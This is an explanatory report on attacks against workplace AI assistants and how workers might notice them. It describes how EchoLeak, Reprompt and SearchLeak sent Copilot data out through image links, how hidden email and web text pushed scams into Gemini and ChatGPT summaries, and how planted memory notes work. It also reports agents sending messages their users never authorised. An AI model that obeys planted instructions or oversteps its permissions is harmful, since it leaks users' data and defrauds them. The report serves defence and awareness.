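# Attacks on the AI tools people use at work, and how non-specialists could recognise them

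## How attacks reach the AI tools people use at work

An AI assistant is a program built on a language model that answers questions or does tasks for a worker. An agent is an AI assistant that also takes actions, such as sending email, opening websites or buying things. Attackers target both because it is useful to control a program that reads someone's mail and acts in that person's name. Many of these computer security attacks exploit no programming error, because a few sentences placed where the program will read them can have the same effect as malicious code.

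About half of US employees now use AI at work. In August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year and 32% at least a few times a week, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a tracking page from the polling company Gallup. Daily use was 16% overall, 44% in technology and 29% in finance. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, used a stricter definition and found that 45% of US workers use AI for their work at least once a month. The most common uses are writing, research and problem-solving, as Kemp (2026) reported for Gallup in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. In November, Kemp (2026) added in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing. Some of that time is saved because the assistant reads sources for the worker.

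### One request, step by step

When a worker asks an AI tool to "summarise this morning's email", the request passes through several stages before an answer appears, and an attacker could enter at nearly all of them.

When a worker signs in to an AI tool, the browser stores a session token, a piece of data that keeps them signed in without retyping the password. Anyone who copies the token can often use the account as if it were their own. Attackers can get it with infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords, session tokens and files from an infected computer. A *stolen account* exposes old conversations and everything the assistant can reach, without the thief having to trick the model.

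An attack can come from the AI tool itself. A *fake or tampered tool* is an imitation of a real assistant, or a real one that somebody has altered, for instance through an add-on. It can still work well. For example, an imitation may pass each question to a real model, return a good answer, and keep a copy of both.

The assistant reaches the mailbox through a connector, a link that lets it read or act in another service. How much an attacker can gain depends largely on what the connector allows, so an attacker can do less damage through one that only reads mail than through one that can also send it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) passes on a rule for developers that a model should have no more privileges than a stranger while it is processing that stranger's text. An assistant that summarises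 mail from anyone and can also forward any file breaks that rule.

The emails now enter the context, which is all the text a model has before it when it writes an answer, including the developer's standing instructions and the worker's request. An attacker can put instructions in material the assistant reads, and the assistant then follows them as if they came from the user. These are *planted instructions*, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. EchoLeak, for example, was an email that could make Microsoft Copilot leak files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds calendar events, web pages and desktop notifications as possible carriers, and notes that images, video and audio can also carry instructions. For an agent that browses, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts every web page, embedded document and advertisement as a possible carrier.

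*Data poisoning* is a slower attack, in which someone plants false or harmful material in the data that trains a model or in the data a tool looks things up in. If the assistant checks a supplier's details on the web while it summarises emails, false information from a web page can end up in the summary even though nothing in the mailbox is wrong. Material planted in the training data is already there when the worker first uses the tool.

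Many assistants also keep notes between conversations, called memory, and use them in later answers. An attacker who adds a note there, creating an *altered memory*, needs to succeed only once, because the note keeps affecting answers, possibly long after the worker has deleted the message that planted it.

Workers usually look only at an AI tool's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest that the security firm Gray Swan built around this fact. Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any clue of it out of the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded, about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The successful attacks show that a normal-looking reply is weak evidence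 that nothing happened. The rates don't measure how often such attacks appear in an ordinary inbox, because the contestants were skilled and tried repeatedly.

If the assistant is an agent, the last stage is an action, such as sending a reply or filling in a form. Attacks usually begin at an earlier stage and do their harm here.

### Why a language model confuses instructions with data

Most software keeps commands separate from the data they work on. A well-built database, for example, never runs text typed by a customer as a command. David C argues that language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and it processes requests and documents in the same way. In one example, a job candidate hides a line of text in a CV, and the recruiter's CV-scoring tool treats it as an order to approve the CV.

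Developers label the parts of the context with role tags, which show whether text comes from the developer, the user, the model's own reasoning or an outside source that a tool fetched. Training teaches the model to give some roles more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful practice that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

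Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then tagged messages from real users as tool output. If the tags governed how the model represents text, the probe should have classed these messages as tool output. Instead, across four models, it gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88% and "tool output" never more than 20%. The models represented text that sounded like a user's as user text, even when it was tagged as tool output.

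Ye and colleagues put one fixed command, to send out a private file, into web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the wording around it in 212 ways. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least user-like, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most user-like. In another test, the planted text imitated the model's own reasoning, and the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on models that had mostly resisted plainer attacks. They conclude that when models resist an attack, it is mainly because training has made its pattern familiar, so a new pattern can get through.

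Ye and colleagues probed four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and left larger ones to future work. Their method also assumes that roles correspond to straight-line directions in a model's internal activity. In a later paper, *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied smaller models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They found that a probe could tell a command the user wanted carried out from the same command included only as text to summarise. It scored about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the formatting suggested the wrong answer. But in one of the models, changing that signal in the earlier stages of processing never altered which tool the model chose, while changing it in later stages changed 82% to 98% of the choices, so a model can carry the right information and still act on the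 wrong text. The 0.92 result narrows the claim of Ye and colleagues but doesn't overturn it, because no attacker was imitating the user in that test.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that these attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space. The proof applies only where nothing enforces a separation between the two, so it does not rule out perfect prevention in a model designed to enforce one.

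Defences are imperfect but can still be good, and they have improved quickly. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5 model was much better at resisting planted instructions during coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports that attacks on the browsing agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time, against 5.5% for the previous model. Developers are still looking for weaknesses. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's contests continued through August 2026, and several AI companies are sponsoring a new bounty for successful attacks.

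Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly, it would still be open to attack, because a false statement can have the same effect as an instruction. They wrote pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that company policy already allowed the assistant to reply or made a neutral remark. Two programs that detect planted instructions could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on the same scale as above. They then gave the emails to an assistant whose user had allowed it only to read. An open model sent a reply anyway in 54% of cases with the false claim and 50% without it. A version with extra training against planted instructions replied more often, in 88% and 85% of cases. When a second model could rewrite the emails after each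 failure, it got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, up from under 1%. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission.

The "always" in the paper's title rests on a short argument. Suppose someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent can't check whether this is true or an attacker made it up. Because the text is the same either way, the agent must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It wrongly refuses a true claim with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly pays a false one with probability *p*. These error rates add up to 1 whatever the value of *p*, so a stricter rule only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

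The argument holds only when the agent cannot check a claim. An agent that can verify the sender, look up the approval or ask the user does not face the dilemma for that claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that their theorem does not show such indistinguishable cases will always exist, and that defences are not futile. They predict that uncheckable claims will become more common as agents work with less supervision. Their experiments are also limited because the attacking model knew the assistant's standing instructions and had up to 45 tries per scenario, which is more than most senders of email get.

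### A mistake, an attack on the tool, or a scam

A worker sees none of this. Suppose the morning summary includes the line "Your supplier has changed its bank details; please use the new account for today's invoice." That line could have at least three different causes.

It could be an ordinary mistake, because models mix up messages and invent details. It could be an attack on the tool, in which text in one of the emails, perhaps invisible to a human reader, made the assistant add the line. Or it could be a scam aimed at the worker, in which a fraudster wrote a normal email with false bank details and the assistant summarised it accurately. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic making the same distinction between phishing emails, which try to fool people, and planted instructions, which get an AI to cause harm without its user's knowledge.

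Opening the original email helps tell some of these cases apart. If the claim is plainly visible there, the summary was faithful, and a phone call to a known number can settle whether the sender is honest. If the claim is missing, the tool went wrong, but the worker still cannot tell whether it was an accident or an attack. An error that would benefit someone, say by moving money or prompting a click on a link, is a weak hint of an attack, since an accidental error can look profitable too and a careful attacker may want something less obvious.

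Frequent AI mistakes also make attacks harder to notice. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in *الذكاء الاصطناعي لا يقلل وقت العمل كما تتوهم.. هل تعرف لماذا؟* that 21% of frequent users in Gallup's survey spend more time checking and correcting what AI produces. Someone who fixes wrong summaries every week has little reason to suspect that an attack caused the next one.

Agents can do alarming things even when there is no attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads in which a colleague made two requests. The user had authorised one but not the other, which was to message an outside contact. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent none, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. A strange email in the sent folder may therefore be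 the result of vague permissions rather than an attack.

The refund email is hard to categorise. It contains a lie but no hidden instruction, and the same text that would be an ordinary scam if sent to a person becomes an attack on the tool when sent to an agent that can pay refunds.

### Three questions for every case

To work out what happened in any incident, and whether the worker could have noticed, it helps to ask where the attacker got in, what the worker saw, and what would have revealed the attack.

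The answer to the last question is often something other than what was on the screen. For non-specialists, a sign is anything a worker could see without specialist tools that distinguishes an attack from normal use. A strange entry in the assistant's memory list would count, even if the worker never opens that list. David C advises developers to keep records such as the full text going into and out of the model and any failed attempts to use a tool. These records could also expose an attack, but they are not signs, because workers normally can't see them.

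## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. It answers questions using the worker's own emails, files and chats. According to *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak company data by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

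Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, said the team had spent about three months working out how Copilot worked, looking for a flaw of this kind. Aim reported it to Microsoft privately. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found further problems in May, and then repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft made it public on 11 June 2025. Gruss thought five months was very slow, and blamed this partly on how new the problem was to Microsoft's teams.

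Security databases give each flaw an identifying number (EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711) and a severity score out of 10. The GCVE database (2025) lists two scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score is higher because, unlike the US score, it reflects a judgement that the flaw could affect systems beyond Copilot and let an attacker alter some data.

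Nobody has reported a malicious use of EchoLeak. Microsoft said attackers had not exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim knew of no affected customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Microsoft's account matters most because the company runs the servers, but in its statement to Goldman it did not describe how it had checked.

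### How the data could get out

The attacker needed only an employee's email address, not access to Copilot. When a worker asks Copilot a question, a search step first collects emails, files and chat messages that seem relevant and adds them to the context. Goldman's article describes Copilot as reading mail in the background, but in the more technical accounts by Reddy and Gujral and by Ravia (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, 2025), the email reaches the model only after the worker asks something. So "zero-click" means that the worker did not have to open the email or follow a link, though they still had to use Copilot in their normal work.

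Ravia, who heads the Aim research team that found the flaw, says the team wrote a long test email about many everyday office subjects so that Copilot's search would pick it up for many different questions. Microsoft had a program that checked incoming text for planted instructions. Aim got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. A filter that blocked every email containing a request would block much ordinary business mail.

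Once the email was in the context beside the worker's own files, its instructions made Copilot pick out the most sensitive information there and write it into a web address. When a browser requests a web address, the site receives the whole address, including any data added to the end. An ordinary link would have sent the data only when the worker clicked it. Aim instead had Copilot present the address as that of an image, which browsers load automatically, so the data could leave as soon as the answer appeared on the screen.

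Microsoft had two defences against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from a list of approved sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from other sites, and this service passed the address, with the data in it, to the attacker. Both gaps were conventional weaknesses in web software, and an attacker could use them because Copilot would write what an outsider's email asked for.

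The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context. Ravia lists the chat history, any files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name and organisation. The information exposed would have depended largely on what the worker was asking about, so a question about the canteen menu would probably have exposed less than one about a planned merger.

### Why three ordinary abilities are dangerous together

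Willison (2025) applied a rule of thumb he calls the "lethal trifecta" to EchoLeak. Under this rule, a system is open to this kind of theft when it has access to private data, takes in text that an attacker could have written, and can send data out.

Removing any one of the three stops the theft. An assistant that reads outside email but has no private data has nothing worth stealing. If it sees private files but no outside text, an outsider can't give it instructions. If it has both but no way to send data out, an outsider could still mislead it into giving the worker a false answer, but couldn't get the files.

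The first two are unavoidable for an assistant that reads a worker's mail, since anyone can send the worker an email. The third is easy to overlook. Copilot could leak data just by showing a picture, but it could not send email by itself, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so a worker or manager who checked its permissions would have had little reason to worry.

Ravia and Willison disagree about whether the attack needs its own name. Aim called it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use information from inside it without the user's consent. Aim considered the email's reference to information outside the email the clearest warning. Ravia argues that a precise name helps people build a precise defence, as happened with some older kinds of software flaw. Willison replies that the pattern is not new, because it relies on the usual confusion of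 instructions with data and because researchers had already shown similar thefts in about a dozen products.

Both accounts lead to much the same defences. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should leave outside emails out of its answers about internal matters unless the worker asks for them, though it would then miss some relevant messages. They also assessed which defences should stop each step of the attack, and they expect that labelling outside text as untrusted would not be enough to prevent the automatic leak, but that strict limits on where images can load from would. They ran no tests of their own, but their doubt about labelling fits what Ye and colleagues found about role tags.

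### What the worker saw, and what was recorded elsewhere

Suppose an employee receives Aim's email and doesn't open it. Two days later she asks Copilot about the company's leave policy, and its answer may well be correct. Reddy and Gujral say that at most she would see what looked like a broken link or image, which people see online all the time.

She could not have traced the answer to the email either. Copilot normally refers to the material it has used, but the planted text contained an instruction not to mention the email. The same can happen with other AI tools. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Will the User Ever Know?* that a hijacked agent's final answer may leave out what the attacker got it to do.

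Some attacks put a false statement in the answer, which the worker can check, and an agent that takes actions may leave a message in the sent folder. EchoLeak left neither of these signs. Someone who opened the email might have found it odd, because it was long and covered several unrelated personnel subjects. But an odd email isn't evidence that data has left the company, and the attack did not depend on anyone reading it.

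The better evidence would have been in places the worker can't see. Microsoft's systems handled the question, the retrieved documents and Copilot's answer, including the suspicious image address. The Teams service handled the outgoing request, which would probably have looked like routine traffic to Microsoft in the company's own network monitoring. David C advises developers to keep records of model input and output, and Reddy and Gujral recommend logging outgoing traffic as well, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

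Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no user behaviour or administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Aim sells protection for AI tools and so benefits from alarming conclusions, but Microsoft made the repair entirely on its own servers, which supports Aim's claim. Reddy and Gujral propose changes that would give workers something to notice, such as a label on any answer that draws on an outside source, or a request for permission before Copilot contacts an unfamiliar site.

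Because an attack would show no visible signs, the lack of known victims is only partly reassuring. Researchers found EchoLeak by looking for it and reported it. A criminal who found a similar flaw first would have kept quiet, and the victims would have had no reason to complain.

### Reprompt needed one click

In January 2026 the security company Varonis published a related attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. According to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), a link to Copilot can contain a ready-made request, which Copilot carries out as soon as the page opens, as if the user had typed it. The feature is meant for convenience, but an attacker could put their own request in such a link and send it to someone. The link would lead to a genuine Microsoft address.

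The theft started with one click, after which Copilot contacted the attacker's server and received further instructions. Each reply from the server could build on what Copilot had already revealed. The attacker could use these instructions to find out which files the victim had opened that day, where they lived or what holidays they had planned. Copilot's safeguard against leaks applied only to the first web request. The exchange continued after the victim closed the chat because their session stayed valid.

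Unlike EchoLeak, Reprompt didn't require the victim to ask Copilot anything or connect it to any other service. It also gave the victim slightly more to notice, because Copilot opened with a request they hadn't written. That request showed only the start of the attack, since the later instructions came from the attacker's server.

Varonis advises users to read any pre-filled request before running it and to close the session if Copilot behaves strangely. Neither step would have done much against Reprompt, because the request ran when the page loaded and closing the chat did not stop it. The advice to be cautious about links that open AI tools is more useful, as long as people don't treat a genuine Microsoft address as proof of safety.

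Microsoft received the report in August 2025 and patched the flaw in January 2026. The flaw did not affect businesses using Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it could have affected employees who used the consumer version for work.

### SearchLeak is a different flaw

SearchLeak, which Varonis published in June 2026, did reach the business version. It is easy to confuse with EchoLeak because the names are similar and both flaws are officially titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describe two more Copilot flaws with that title, so the CVE number is the safest way to tell them apart. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* correctly treats EchoLeak and SearchLeak as separate, but says that EchoLeak used instructions in documents, when Aim's attack used an email.

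| Flaw | Copilot version | What the victim had to do | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Microsoft 365 Copilot, for businesses | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | June 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal, for consumers | Click one link | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Microsoft 365 Copilot, for businesses | Click one link | June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal, for consumers | Click one link | August 2026 |

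Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link that opened Copilot's business search page with the attacker's request already filled in, much as in Reprompt. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox, calendar or files and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser tried to load the image while the answer was still appearing, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, then passed the address to the attacker. Even an email's subject line can be valuable, because some contain one-time codes for signing in to other services.

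SearchLeak also bypassed the training that teaches models to distrust instructions in emails and web pages, because its instructions arrived where the user's own request normally goes.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) scores SearchLeak 6.5, although Microsoft also rates it critical. It adds that the company had already fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks using it. The US database's 7.5 for EchoLeak is based on the same factors, except that SearchLeak required the victim to click, which lowered its score by one point.

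Microsoft fixed a third one-click flaw on 18 August 2026, about eight months after Varonis reported it (Varonis, *CoSnitch*, 2026). The flaw affected the consumer version of Copilot and could expose a user's email, calendar and chat history (Kantra, *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, 2026). Other companies' assistants have had similar problems. In January 2026 The Hacker News listed GeminiJack, in which instructions hidden in a shared document, calendar invitation or email could extract company data from Google's Gemini Enterprise, and ZombieAgent, which used ChatGPT's connections to other services and needed no click.

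The one-click attacks were a little easier for workers to spot than EchoLeak. For SearchLeak, Varonis suggests looking out for Microsoft 365 links that end in a long string of encoded text, and reporting any time Copilot starts searching email without being asked. An unrequested search is a real sign, because Copilot normally searches when the worker asks it to. Varonis says a victim might see Copilot "thinking" for a moment and then an odd reply, but by then the data has gone. Reporting it quickly could still help, for example by giving the company time to cancel a stolen sign-in code. A long link is weaker evidence, since many harmless links are just as long and few people read to the end of them.

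## Hidden text that puts a scam into an AI summary

EchoLeak stole data silently, and the answer on the worker's screen could still be correct. Other attackers want to change the answer, because a worker may act on it. In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that used a single email to target both the recipient and the AI assistant that might summarise it.

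According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample looked like ordinary internal correspondence. The same mailbox appeared as sender and recipient, and the message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge email by the sender's reputation. The attackers attached a password-protected file for the recipient to open and put the password in the message. Barracuda says such files are a blind spot for conventional email security. Opening this one would have led to stolen passwords or malicious software. The attackers also added hidden instructions for the AI assistant. If the recipient ignored the email, those instructions could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent in its next summary.

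Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Infosecurity Magazine's account describes what the hidden text could do, but mentions no assistant that followed it and no worker who opened the file because of a summary. The finding is therefore good evidence that criminals are trying this, but weak evidence that it works. Barracuda also has a commercial interest, since its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already promoted its products as a defence against planted instructions. Another security company, Darktrace, was more restrained, and in May 2026 its *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) put the number of confirmed victims of such attacks at only a handful.

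A much larger Barracuda figure counts phishing emails padded with hidden, harmless text so that security filters would class them as safe. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) records more than a million of them. In one case, the padding came from a romance novel (The Hacker News, 2026). Because the text was meant to mislead filters, the figure doesn't show how many attackers are hiding text for AI assistants to read.

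### How an email can contain text its reader never sees

Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum that the email standard allows headers, plain text and HTML (the code that formats a message), and that some of this never appears on the screen. Barracuda found four common hiding places: comments in the HTML, text that the sender has styled to be invisible, encoded text, and "zero-width" characters, which take up no space. Highlighting the whole message with the mouse may reveal white text on a white background, but it won't reveal a comment in the HTML.

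Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how each tool extracts and prepares an email, as Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*. The model receives the hidden text if the tool passes on the email's underlying code, but not if it passes on only what a person would see. Workers usually cannot tell which kind of tool they have.

Barracuda recommends that companies strip out hidden elements before an assistant reads a message. Apollo Raines, a software developer whom Arntz interviewed, agrees but calls this filtering an arms race, because each new way of encoding text opens another gap. Both also want a person to approve payments, so that someone can still catch a planted request that gets through.

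### Earlier demonstrations in Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT

Researchers had shown the technique more than a year before Barracuda's report. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described an attack on Gemini in Google Workspace, Google's office software. A researcher had reported it to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems. The attacker put an invisible instruction in the body of an email. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added a warning to its summary that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised, with a phone number that would have connected them to the attacker.

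The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter would have found only harmless prose. Figueroa rated the risk as moderate. An attacker could send such emails in bulk, but each victim had to ask for a summary and act on it. Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of real attackers using the method (TechBriefly, 2025). It had already published countermeasures after similar reports in 2024, but Figueroa found that the technique still worked.

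In March 2026 the security company Permiso reported the same weakness in Microsoft Copilot's email summaries, in *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*. Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti said in Underhill's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (2026) that the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the attacker's text became once it appeared inside the assistant. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it is plausible because many workers have learned to distrust an unexpected email and far fewer have been trained to distrust a summary.

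Permiso then tested web pages instead of email in *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026. The researchers added text to a project's description on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They opened the page in the Firefox browser and chose the menu option that has ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT produced a genuine summary, followed by a notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account. The notice included a link to an address the researchers had chosen, and nothing on the screen showed that the notice came from the web page.

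In a second version, a QR code replaced the link. A worker who scans the code with a phone loses the protections on the office computer, such as blocked sites and the preview that appears when the mouse hovers over a link. ChatGPT also loaded the QR code image automatically, which let the attacker see that someone had just summarised the page, along with their IP address and type of browser. The researchers got the same behaviour from an ordinary page about Kosovo that they hosted themselves, so the problem was not specific to GitHub. They say Firefox was not at fault either, since it only passed the page to ChatGPT.

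OpenAI's response was less clear than Google's. Permiso reported the problem on 29 April, and OpenAI said the next day that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given. A fuller report on 1 May was first labelled "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate, so somebody else had apparently already reported the issue. Permiso's timeline shows no fix before publication. According to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), the technology news site The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day Permiso published.

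The Hacker News lists a related flaw in BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. Instructions hidden in a normal-looking article produced a summary that led users to approve an authorisation step. BrowserOS's developers have since fixed the flaw.

### An invoice whose summary adds a change of bank details

Barracuda's examples include an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a fake priority action, which is to change the supplier's payment details. The following invented case works the same way.

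Dana pays invoices for a small company. She receives a message that appears to come from the firm that prints the company's brochures, and an attacker has hidden an instruction below the signature. Without opening the message, Dana asks her AI assistant what needs doing this morning, and the printing invoice is on the list.

| Detail | What the visible email contains | What the summary contains |
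|---|---|---|
| Amount | £4,860 | £4,860 |
| Due date | 30 November | 30 November |
| Bank details | No mention | "Priority: switch to the supplier's new account before paying" |

Hiding the request helps the attacker because many finance staff know that an email announcing new bank details may be a fraud, and some companies have a rule for handling one. Dana never sees such an email. She sees the change as an item on a to-do list, alongside the correct amount and date.

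The sign is a request in the summary that doesn't appear in the visible text of the original. Dana can check by opening the email and looking for any mention of a bank account. She should also check earlier messages in the conversation, which the assistant may have used, and other emails from that morning, because it may have attached a real request to the wrong sender. If she can't find a source for the request, she shouldn't act on it, whether it came from an attacker or a mistake by the assistant. She can hold the payment, ring the printer on a number she already has and report the summary to whoever runs the company's IT.

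It makes more sense to check a summary against its source only where it asks for something an attacker would want, such as a payment, a password, a phone call or a click. Checking every line would use up the time the summary was meant to save. Figueroa suggests that companies automatically scan Gemini's output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and workers can look for the same things themselves.

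### When comparing the summary with the original does not help

Comparing the summary with the original email would have done little against the campaign that Barracuda reported. The request to open an attachment was in the visible email, and the hidden text could only make it seem more important. A worker who checked would have found the attachment, the password and what looked like a colleague's address, all matching the summary. Only the word "urgent" would have lacked support, and assistants routinely make that sort of judgement. The attackers also wanted the worker to open the email, so checking the original is safe only if the worker doesn't open attachments or follow links.

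The check can also mislead when the planted text is visible, as Permiso's addition to the GitHub page was. A user who went back to look for the new-device notice would have found those words on the page, and someone skimming a long page might have taken the match as confirmation. A closer reader would have noticed that the passage was about how to write a summary, which is odd in a description of software.

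For alerts like this, it is more useful to ask how the source could have the information. A stranger who writes a page about a software project can't know which devices are signed in to a reader's ChatGPT account, and a supplier wouldn't know that a customer's Gmail password had leaked. Figueroa advises treating Gemini's summaries as information and never as official security alerts. A reader who is worried about an account can check it by opening its settings directly, without using the link or phone number in the summary.

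An ordinary scam invoice, with the false bank details in visible text, also passes the comparison. Only the phone call to the printer exposes it.

Omissions are even harder to spot. Suppose the real printer emails all its customers to warn them that a criminal has broken into its mailbox, and hidden text in another message makes the assistant leave that warning out. Dana would have no suspicious line to check, and summaries normally leave things out. She would have to read the whole inbox to find the missing warning. None of the examples in Infosecurity Magazine's account works this way, though victims would be unlikely to discover an attack that did.

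### How common planted instructions are on the public web

Nobody has published a count of the emails that carry instructions for AI assistants, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) gives a count for web pages. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites).

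The researchers took phrases that earlier research and industry reports had linked to planted instructions and swapped in similar words to make a list of 3,963. They found 27,860 matches in the archive, but many were harmless because tutorials and news articles about these attacks quote the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches in groups, then checked the doubtful ones individually. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or roughly one page in 124,000.

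Khodayari and colleagues also used two search services that scan internet-connected machines directly, which brought the total to 15,387. They searched these services specifically for planted instructions, so the extra cases are better evidence of which kinds are in use than of how common they are. The table gives the main aims across the full set. One instruction can have several aims, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

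| Aim | Instructions found | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI tool | 8,894 | Making it produce random numbers or nonsense |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Forbidding the reuse of personal or copyrighted material |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | Asking any AI to include a particular word in its reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Overriding the task with no evident purpose |
| Promoting something | 1,521 | Demanding praise, citations or a positive review |
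| Extracting secrets | 13 | Asking for hidden instructions or confidential data |

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had planted about 81% of the instructions in their own pages, and the main targets were automated tools that collect data. The list has no category for fake security alerts or altered payment details, although some could be among the unclear cases. The closest match to the attacks on Gemini and ChatGPT is a group of 1,262 instructions, all on a single host, to send the user to a different website.

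About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser never displays. More than half were in HTTP headers, technical notes that a server sends with each page. Many of the rest were in the displayed part but disguised, for example in tiny lettering or in the same colour as the background. Comparing a summary with the page works best when the instruction is hidden in these ways, because the reader sees the scam in the summary but no trace of it on the page.

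Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions worked in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarised web pages supplied in four formats. Models followed the planted instruction in at most 8% of cases, with the highest rate among smaller models given the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Converting a page to plain text removes the clues that a sentence came from a comment or a header, so it looks like any other sentence. These low rates apply mostly to crude, recycled wording, as 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. Permiso, by contrast, wrote its text specifically for a summary, and ChatGPT followed it.

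The count is a minimum. Khodayari and colleagues processed only half of one month's archive, and Common Crawl misses pages that nothing links to. The archive also contains only public pages, not the emails, shared documents and internal sites that a workplace assistant reads most. Their search could find only wording close to phrases already on the list. The hidden text in Figueroa's example asked Gemini to add a message without telling it to disregard earlier instructions, so a list built around such commands could easily miss it. Encoded text could also escape the search. The reviewers may have raised the count slightly by accepting every match in an HTTP header as genuine, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there.

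## Planted entries in an assistant's memory

Hidden text in an email or web page usually distorts one summary, but a note planted in the assistant's memory can also distort later answers in unrelated conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary companies were trying to plant such notes to promote themselves, and called the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

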